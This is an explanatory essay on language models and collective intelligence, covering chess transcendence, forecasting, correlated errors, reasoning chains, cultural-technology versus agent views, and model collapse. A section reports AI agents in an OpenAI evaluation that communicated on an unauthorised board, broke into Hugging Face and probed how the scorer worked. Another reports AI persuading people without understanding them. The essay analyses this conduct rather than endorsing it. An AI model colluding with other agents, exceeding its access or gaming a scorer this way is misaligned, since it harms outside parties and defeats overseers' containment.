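Suppose a model has learned from many mediocre chess players, and in some position it gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and two blunders 0.3 each. At T = 1 it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players did. At T = 0.25 each probability is raised to the power of 4, giving 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081. Dividing these by their sum, 0.0418, gives new probabilities of about 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19. At T = 0.1 the best move gets about 0.90, and close to zero the model almost always plays it, in effect choosing the move that would win a vote among the players it learned from.

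Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained models with 50 million weights to predict the written record of each game, without giving them the rules, the board position or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength levels, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

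At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 never exceeded its cap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players it learned from were too similar, since players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than those rated up to 1000. In their view, a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but random errors alone don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player.

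Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder at different moments.

These results are modest in chess terms, because even at its best the model capped at 1000 should lose more games than it wins against Stockfish's lowest level. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors does not show that a model has ideas no human expert could have had. A low temperature also favours the most common answer even when it is wrong, so if most players fall for a trap, the model will make the same mistake nearly every time.

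### Relying on the right people

On a specialised subject such as cryptography, the majority is often wrong, so voting cannot explain how a chatbot answers questions better than most people do. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the voting effect skill denoising and add two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. In skill selection, the model follows whoever knows the subject. In skill generalization, it combines facts when no single source knew all of them. They tested all three with simulated experts writing about invented people and places, so they knew what each expert had got right.

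In the denoising test, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors on the rest. A model trained on their writing got over 80% right, because the experts' errors were scattered over many different answers while their correct answers agreed.

In the test of skill selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects. The model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, but it did worse when they wrote more about other subjects. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, for the model to outperform both, the one who is better on a question must on average also be more likely to have written about it. That condition probably holds for cryptography, which few laypeople write about, and probably fails for dieting.

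Skill generalization was harder. Suppose one expert knows who founded a company, another knows where that founder was born, and the model has to name the birthplace of the company's founder. A model with a billion weights answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. Naming the founder splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could have answered, so the model can rely on selection.

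The models were small and the sentences came from templates, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems. But the experiments establish that a model can outperform each of its sources without any new contact with them. They don't address whether a model can discover skills that no source had.

### Forecasting against human crowds

Forecasting real events is a good test because nobody knows the answers yet, so they cannot be in the training text. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the median forecast of twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with that of 925 human participants on 31 yes-or-no questions. The questions came from a tournament that ran on the forecasting site Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024.

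Each forecast received a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The crowd of models scored 0.20 and the crowd of people 0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only 31 questions, the test could have missed a moderate real difference.

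GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd it belonged to, although this gap was not statistically significant either. The models also shared a bias towards "yes". Their average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened, and averaging cannot correct an error that most of the models share.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 received the human median forecast and could revise their own. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's forecast with the human median did slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.14. So at that time, the human crowd still had information that the models lacked or failed to use.

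Models have since improved a great deal. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put people ahead, but projected that AI systems could overtake its general community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth.

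*Telling the Future*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. It is also unsettled how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

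A typical leading AI forecaster is a general-purpose model inside a program that guides its research and starts other agents to help, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One such system started three agents and consulted 16 websites within two minutes. The best systems use models from different companies to investigate parts of a question and debate the answer, according to Hindustan Times. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models on their own are only about six months behind, so the added programs and agents may matter less over time. For now, the systems that beat human crowds are themselves partly crowds of models and agents, and they get their facts from news and records that people publish.

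### When models make the same mistakes

Combining models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Each of the 160 had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among these at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

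*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong, so better models do not solve the problem of shared errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote missed some of those answers because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The errors were plainly not independent, though a vote that gives weak and strong models equal weight can do worse than the best model even when errors are independent.

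Models also give similar answers to requests that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and scored similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers by one model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos when asked for one for a self-help page.

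Those numbers overstate the convergence, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence is left to explain. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody can tell whether models are more alike than people are.

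The two teams agree that some answers are highly concentrated. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. This was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Instructions have limits, however. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives*, warn that models told to play different characters still often give a narrower range of answers than real populations do. (Whether this sameness spreads to the people who use models is another matter.)

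### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

A single model might instead produce its own disagreement. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and developers strengthen this behavior through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines such chains from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems and argues that these models reason well because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives.

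Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the chains for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreement. After adjusting for length, question-and-answer exchanges were about 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's chains than in those of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Gemini also divided each chain among voices. In a chain about rewriting a sentence, for example, one voice proposed new wordings and another objected that a proposal added an idea missing from the original. On transcripts of human debates with the names removed, Gemini assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four, so its count of voices is informative but rough.

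To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of an 8-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They found a pattern that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. (From 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when the pattern was strengthened and fell from 27.1% to 23.8% when it was suppressed.

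They also trained a model with 3 billion weights on the same game, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Questions and disagreements became more frequent, although nothing rewarded them directly. Models first trained on worked solutions written as dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues. After 40 training steps, the dialogue group solved about 38% of the puzzles and the monologue group 28%.

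The steering result supports a narrower claim than the phrase "society of thought" suggests. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern beat strengthening a random non-conversational one by only about 4 percentage points, so most of the doubling is specific to the pattern the team selected. Strengthening that pattern also made the model check its results far more often, but the team estimates that this explains less than half of the gain.

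It is also generally hard to tell how a model reasons from the text it writes. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that written chains often do not reflect how a model reached its answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that better scores alone cannot separate the effect of the visible text from that of extra computation or hidden activity. Steering changes both the text and the hidden activity, so it does not separate their effects either.

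The most important difference from a group is that the voices are not independent. They come from the same weights, and each continues the text that earlier ones wrote. One voice can catch another's arithmetic slip, but if the model has learned a false date, all the voices share that error. In the small training runs, the voices rarely reconciled their views, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the approaches competed "rather than forming an effective ensemble". They leave open whether such a chain is a simulated group or one mind simulating a group.

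### How much of the advantage has moved inside the model

A single model can have part of a group's advantage. It can pool the judgments of people who never met, discard many of their individual errors and follow specialists on their own subjects, even after those people have stopped contributing. But pooling works because the writers learned different things in different places and therefore disagreed. Sampling at low temperature keeps the most common answer and discards the disagreement. Another model that learned from much the same text will usually have the same most common answer, which may be one reason adding more models to a vote helps so little. Asking one model many times and taking the most frequent answer removes random errors, but not mistakes built into its weights.

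A group of people can correct a mistake they all share if one of them gathers new evidence, but a model without tools cannot, even if its reasoning includes many points of view. The forecasting systems that beat human crowds can gather new evidence, at least from what people have published, and the best of them compare the conclusions of several models. They fit Heylighen's picture of a distributed intelligence better than a single model without tools does, although most of the participants in these systems are models rather than people.

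## Are these models cultural technologies or agents?

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, holds that a language model is more like a library than a mind. She generalized this view in *Science* with the political scientist Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), argues that models let people use information others have gathered, as print and markets do, and that the debate over whether models are intelligent agents rests on a misconception.

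If this is right, a model belongs to Heylighen's network much as a printing press does, and building bigger models will not produce the standalone machine he thought impossible. But developers now run models as AI agents that pursue tasks for hours, which weakens the comparison.

### From print and prices to chatbots

People learn from the experience of others, first through speech and later through pictures, writing, print, film and the Internet. Shalizi calls a technology cultural when it changes how people learn from one another. A steam engine does not do that, although people also have to teach one another how to build one.

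Large societies also need institutions to coordinate millions of people who will never meet. Prices, election results and GDP figures each reduce a vast number of individual decisions to something a person can use. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy because they leave out most of the detail and nobody can recover it from them. These omissions can be harmful. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and gave little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the financial crisis were growing.

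A language model does something similar with text. Unlike a library catalogue, it can also recombine what it holds, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. In this it resembles a market or a bureaucracy, which also reorganises the information it stores.

The last step in Farrell and colleagues' argument is that language models cannot perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, or set themselves new goals, as people and other animals do. They argue that more data and computing power will not supply these capacities. Cultural technologies spread the results of this activity, but they would be useless if nobody discovered anything worth copying. Farrell and colleagues explain hallucinations in the same way, arguing that a language model samples text and has no conception of true and false.

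They also explain why so many people disagree. Large impersonal systems are hard to think about, so people imagine them as characters and talk about markets and states as if these had intentions. Storytellers have always used invented characters to pass on knowledge, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

Shalizi puts the point more strongly in his own essay. He denies that a language model has a goal even in the sense that a thermostat does, when it acts to bring a room back to a set temperature. A model told to be an agent produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, which he considers different from being one. To him, worrying that models will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

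### What a coarse-graining leaves out

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare models with older institutions using the idea of a coarse-graining, a simplified description of something complex that is meant to keep its main features. Mathematically, a coarse-graining maps many different situations to one result. For example, 2 and 8 average to 5, as do 4 and 6, so someone who knows only the average cannot tell which pair it came from.

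Some animals use coarse-grainings too. Macaques exchange signals of submission, and the troop uses these to form a rough consensus about who would beat whom in a fight. Each animal then doesn't need to remember every past encounter.

Whoever controls a coarse-graining can profit from what it leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 2% dirt. A farmer whose wheat contained 3% would get a lower price, but the owner of a grain elevator could mix it with an equal amount of wheat containing 1% and sell it all as top grade. Elevator owners did mix grades this way. Farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system was rigged against them.

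Farrell and Shalizi expect similar problems with AI. A statistical model that performs well on average gives up some accuracy in rare cases, and may not flag them. An official can use an odd case to refine her understanding of a rule, while an automatic classifier applies the boundary it already has. They therefore think models will be very good at translating between the jargons of the American armed services, but poor at noticing the one public comment that raises a problem nobody anticipated. Even very large models fail on obscure facts, which fits this prediction. However, the prediction is about summaries, and we can infer little from it about what a system can do when it gathers new information for itself.

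### Teapots and blickets

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tried to measure the difference between passing on knowledge and discovering it. They gave people and models goals to achieve without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. For the circle, the options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot with a round bottom; and a stove. Choosing the teapot counted as innovation. In a separate imitation task, people and models had to choose the object that went best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

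On the imitation task, GPT-4 scored 83.3%, close to adults (84.9%) and children aged three to seven (88.4%). On the innovation task, adults scored 95.7%, children 85.2% and GPT-4 75.9%. Other models did worse, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored lowest at 8.9%.

The group also used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Some detectors need only one blicket to start, and others need a combination. Four-year-olds worked out how the machine worked by trying blocks on it. Yiu and colleagues described the children's trials and their results to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, but the models failed to infer the right kind of rule.

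Later models have closed much of this gap. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new tool problems, such as digging a hole with a table tennis racket, and made them harder by adding a second object associated with the missing tool. A hundred British adults averaged just under 86%. GPT-4o scored 85% when the prompt told it to assess each object before choosing, but 12 to 14 points below people when it had to answer immediately. Gjerde and colleagues also questioned how the 2023 scores had been interpreted. GPT-4 had trailed children by 9.3 points, which is less than the 10.5 points by which children had trailed adults, and nobody had taken the children's scores to mean that they struggle to innovate.

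Progress on the blicket task was slower. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which language model agents reliably worked out rules where any one blicket could activate the machine, but failed when it took several together. Adults tend to have the same bias. Gopnik then co-wrote a larger comparison, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), in which people and models chose their own tests and decided when to stop. The study renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that the familiar word would not reveal the task.

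Each of four objects could be a nexiom or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of nexioms. To start, the machine needed either any one nexiom or all of them together, so there were 32 hypotheses. A test that cuts the remaining hypotheses from N to M gives log₂(N/M) bits of information, so going from 32 to one takes 5 bits. The "any" rule is easier because a single object that starts the machine must be a nexiom. If two objects start it together, the player still has to find out whether one of them would have been enough.

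The table shows how often each player identified both the right objects and the right rule.

| Player | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

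GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the top human players under the "all" rule, but they chose those players for their perfect accuracy, so no model could have been more accurate. Comparing efficiency is more informative. In the trials they solved under the "all" rule, GPT-5 needed 10.4 tests on average, adults 11.2 and the six top players 8.5.

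GPT-5's score warrants caution for two reasons. Its 24 trials repeated six arrangements four times each at a temperature of zero, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent trials would. Changing the word "blicket" also does not hide the structure of the puzzle, which psychologists have described in print for about 25 years. Yiu and colleagues had already noticed models citing the group's own blicket articles as the source of their answers.

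It is also unclear what a success would prove. Yiu and colleagues reasoned that if a system trained only on language acquires a skill, people could in principle acquire that skill through cultural transmission alone. On this reasoning, a model that picks the teapot shows only that more can be learned from text than they expected, not that the model innovates. That makes the cultural-technology view hard to refute with such tests, because failures support it and successes only extend what counts as learnable from text. The reasoning fits GPT-5 less well, because its developers also trained it by reinforcement learning, and Yiu and colleagues said that some reinforcement learning systems may come closer to seeking truth than language models do.

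Samiei and colleagues found better support for Gopnik's emphasis on action in their human data. One group of adults proposed tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's tests. Under the "all" rule, they identified the right objects 12% of the time, against 69% for people who ran their own tests and 45% for people who only watched. Seeing the outcomes of one's own actions therefore helps a great deal. A model's weights have no such feedback, but GPT-5 had it in this experiment because the software reported the outcome of every test it chose.

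### What the view concedes

Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not be an agent, since human brains manage it. They note that some robots are already attempts at this, but in March 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from human capacities.

They also do not think calling AI a technology makes it unimportant. Print played a large part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and markets and bureaucracies reshaped the world in the nineteenth century. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell places this view between two better-known ones. *AI 2027* describes a near future in which AI systems improve themselves and may escape human control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity, because organisations take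 a long time to change. Farrell thinks both accounts leave out how strange the world already is. For two centuries, people have lived among huge systems that process information, keep expanding and sometimes crush individuals, although nobody inside them intends this and the systems have no desires.

The concession about social effects is hard to dispute, but the one about future agents soon became outdated because it relied on an estimate of how far off such agents were.

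### Systems that work alone for hours

METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete without help. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more.

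These estimates are rough. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The hours measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model runs, and they assume a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. METR's tasks also come with instructions and a way to score the result, so they test whether a system can pursue a goal it is given, but not whether it would choose one itself.

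Even so, an agent that completes such tasks is not passive in the way Heylighen said Watson was. When it edits a program, runs a test, reads the error message and edits again, it acts to close the gap between the present state and a target. A thermostat does the same, so a model in a loop meets the standard that Shalizi said a model by itself fails to meet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the company that made the FineWeb dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

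In August, METR published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

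The harm does not prove that these were agents in Gopnik's sense. Computer worms and markets can harm thousands of people without having goals. But unlike a worm, these agents took steps that nobody had written for them. It is also hard to explain their attack on Hugging Face without mentioning what they were trying to find out. People had set the overall task, but the agents themselves apparently adopted the intermediate goal of understanding the scorer.

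This is only one incident, and it happened during a test of hacking ability, where one would expect models to try hacking. It still counts heavily against the claim that treating such systems as agents is a category error, because the people containing the attack needed to predict what the agents would try next.

### Persuading people without understanding them

Heylighen also doubted that an isolated machine could model human psychology well enough to manipulate people. A June 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford seems to contradict him. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

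Persuading people may require less understanding of them than Heylighen assumed. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* with a game in which a persuader tries to get another player to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust, for nine facts in all. The other player starts without knowing four of these facts and might prefer proposal C. She would switch to B if she learned all four, but to A, the persuader's choice, if she learned only a particular two. To win, the persuader has to reveal only the right facts, and which ones are right depends on what she already knows and what she values.

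In the first experiment, the other player was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. People did moderately well in both versions. But when the other player was a person, o3 was more successful than human persuaders, most clearly when it could see what the person knew and valued.

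Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without working out what they think, for example through rhetoric. Heylighen may therefore have been right that such a machine would lack a good model of human psychology, but wrong to think that people would be safe from it. o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at asking people what they think. The result is also compatible with the cultural-technology view, because o3 could have learned rhetoric from centuries of written speeches, sermons and advertisements. Persuasive skill is therefore weaker evidence of agency than the attack on Hugging Face.

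### The reply from incoherence

In an essay published in May 2026, when AI agents were already in wide use, Farrell and Shalizi argue that these systems are much less purposeful than they look. An optimising algorithm sets a model's weights during training, but the finished model does not optimise anything. They add that models increasingly turn into "hot messes" as they reason for longer, and that making them larger will not readily solve this.

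They take the phrase from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026), which runs the same model on the same task many times and divides its errors into bias and variance. The same division explains why crowds outperform their individual members. A model's error is all bias if it makes the same mistake every time, as one would expect from a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal, and mostly variance if it fails differently each time. Hägele and colleagues found that variance's share of the error grew the longer models reasoned and acted, and in several settings it was greater for larger models than for smaller ones.

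This is good evidence against the idea that Farrell and Shalizi most want to discredit, that of a machine patiently following a secret plan. It is weaker evidence on whether a system can pursue a goal at all. Suppose one model has an error of 40, half of it variance, and its successor has an error of 10, of which 80% is variance. The successor's failures are less coherent, but its variance has fallen from 20 to 8 and its bias from 20 to 2. METR's measurements suggest that something like this has happened, since models can now finish much longer tasks. People are often incoherent too, and that is not usually a reason to deny that they are agents.

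### A summary inside an agent

Distinguishing a model's weights from the system that uses them resolves much of the dispute. The weights alone cannot perceive or act, and pre-training gives them a lossy summary of what people wrote. An AI agent that uses the weights gets information about the world through its tools, changes course in response and sets itself intermediate goals. The comparison with markets also allows for this, since a firm that uses prices to decide what to make has goals even though the prices do not.

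But the firm has people in it, and Shalizi could object that ordinary software cannot turn a summary into an agent by consulting it repeatedly. One answer is that the weights of current models are no longer only a summary, because reinforcement learning with checkable rewards favours whatever succeeded, whether or not people usually write that way. Shalizi mentions in a footnote that developers can deliberately train a model towards a different distribution from that of its training text, and he thinks the possibilities are huge.

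Deployed systems still lack part of what Farrell and colleagues require of an agent. Their weights stay fixed, so they lose whatever they learn during a task unless the software saves notes for later runs. A person or company also normally sets their overall task. A system that pursued its own aims for months would remove most of the remaining doubt, but METR does not test for this.

Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, has since used both descriptions in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). The essay calls every weight in a model a compressed residue of human communication, but it also describes agents that copy themselves, hand out subtasks and combine the results. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas agree with Farrell and Shalizi that we shouldn't expect a single godlike machine, but they still expect very powerful AI in the form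 of large societies of people and agents.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions and remedies. If a model is a summary, it should do worst on subjects people seldom wrote about, and its main effect on society should be to shift power between those who produce information and those who own the models. The remedies would resemble those developed for print and finance, such as peer review, libel law and deposit insurance. If a deployed system is an agent, it should sometimes find ways to reach its goal that its developers overlooked, and the damage it can do should depend on what it has access to. Properly isolating the agents would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but libel law and peer review would not have.

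## Does a trained model still need people to supply its knowledge?

A trained model disconnected from the Internet today would still be able to explain photosynthesis and correct French essays next year, but it would have no information about who had won an election in the meantime. A model's knowledge stops at its cut-off date, the date of the newest text in its training data. Its knowledge of the months just before that date is also patchy, because people keep writing about an event for years afterward.

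### Search and retraining

Most chatbots find information from after the model's training cut-off by searching the web. The chatbot's software adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model uses that text to answer. Searching does not change the model's weights. To update them, developers have to collect newer text and either train the existing model further or train a new one.

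Both methods draw on work that people are still doing. An answer about last night's election depends on the officials who counted the votes and the reporters who published the result. Some fresh information, such as weather station readings, needs no writer, but people still install and maintain the stations. Even the makers of SYNTH, a training corpus that *It's All Training* (2026) presents as fully synthetic, added documents about recent events and AI research that were newer than their copy of Wikipedia.

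Retraining a model on only human-written text has become harder, because models now write some of the new text on the web. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified, including pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. This raises the question of what happens when models learn from other models.

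### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) report that models degrade when they are trained on the output of earlier models, a process they call model collapse. At first a model loses rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution. Later it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and usually varies much less. Most of the damage occurs because each round of training uses a finite sample, which can leave some cases out. Imperfect network designs and training methods can add errors.

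For example, suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10, so the variance is 100. We measure 100 people and fit a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. Then we throw the measurements away, draw 100 imaginary people from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to their heights, and repeat.

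The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean fits the sample better than the true mean does, so the estimate is too low on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n, or 99/100 here. After k rounds the expected variance is

100 × 0.99ᵏ

which is 99 after one round, about 90 after ten and about 37 after a hundred.

At a variance of 37, the standard deviation is about 6 centimetres. If the mean stayed at 170, the share of people taller than 180 centimetres would fall from 16% to 5%. The share taller than two metres would fall much further, from one in 740 to about one in 2.8 million. The mean also drifts, typically by about 8 centimetres over the hundred rounds.

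Rare opinions can vanish in the same way. If one writer in 200 holds some view, a sample of 100 texts has a 61% chance of omitting it. A model that matches this sample exactly gives the view a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues' theorem divides by 99 instead of 100, which removes the average shrinkage. The variance still goes to zero with probability one, because random percentage changes don't cancel out. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original.

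They also tested Meta's OPT language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, fine-tuned the next generation on the replacement, and so on. By the fifth generation, when prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the model produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. But when they also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

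Heylighen's claim that a closed machine approaches a fixed point gets better support from model collapse than from the square roots in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, because the claim can be proved in the sampling example. Any sample can lose a variant, and lost variants never return, so the process stops only when a single outcome is left. But the proof assumes that each round discards the original data and accepts whatever the last model produced, and developers don't have to do either.

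### Keeping the human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it. They worked out the second case exactly for linear regression, where a model estimates d unknown coefficients from T noisy examples per round. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already worked out the first. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected squared error after n rounds is

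replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

adding: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 coefficients, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the error starts at 0.1. After 100 rounds it is 10 if new data replace the old, but only 0.16 if new data are added to the old. Error grows less when data accumulate because the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise contributes 1/i² as much to the squared error.

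If each round discards all earlier data but generates a larger synthetic dataset than the last, the error grows more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but still without limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million weights, which they trained on simple children's stories. Error rose when each round's stories replaced the previous ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this was not a test of human writing. In a similar experiment on pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved broad features such as gender, but the model seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. A model can therefore lose some of the tails even when keeping the original data holds down its average error.

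Researchers disagree about whether accumulation solves the problem, partly because they define collapse differently. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers. Some researchers count any rise in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. One image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which one team called collapse and another did not.

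Schaeffer and colleagues consider complete replacement unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that this loss may affect marginalised communities and languages with little text online earlier and more severely than others.

Later theory also attributes model collapse to where synthetic data come from, rather than to their being synthetic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if that other model learned only from stable sources. It collapses if a chain of training data connects it to a model with no stable source.

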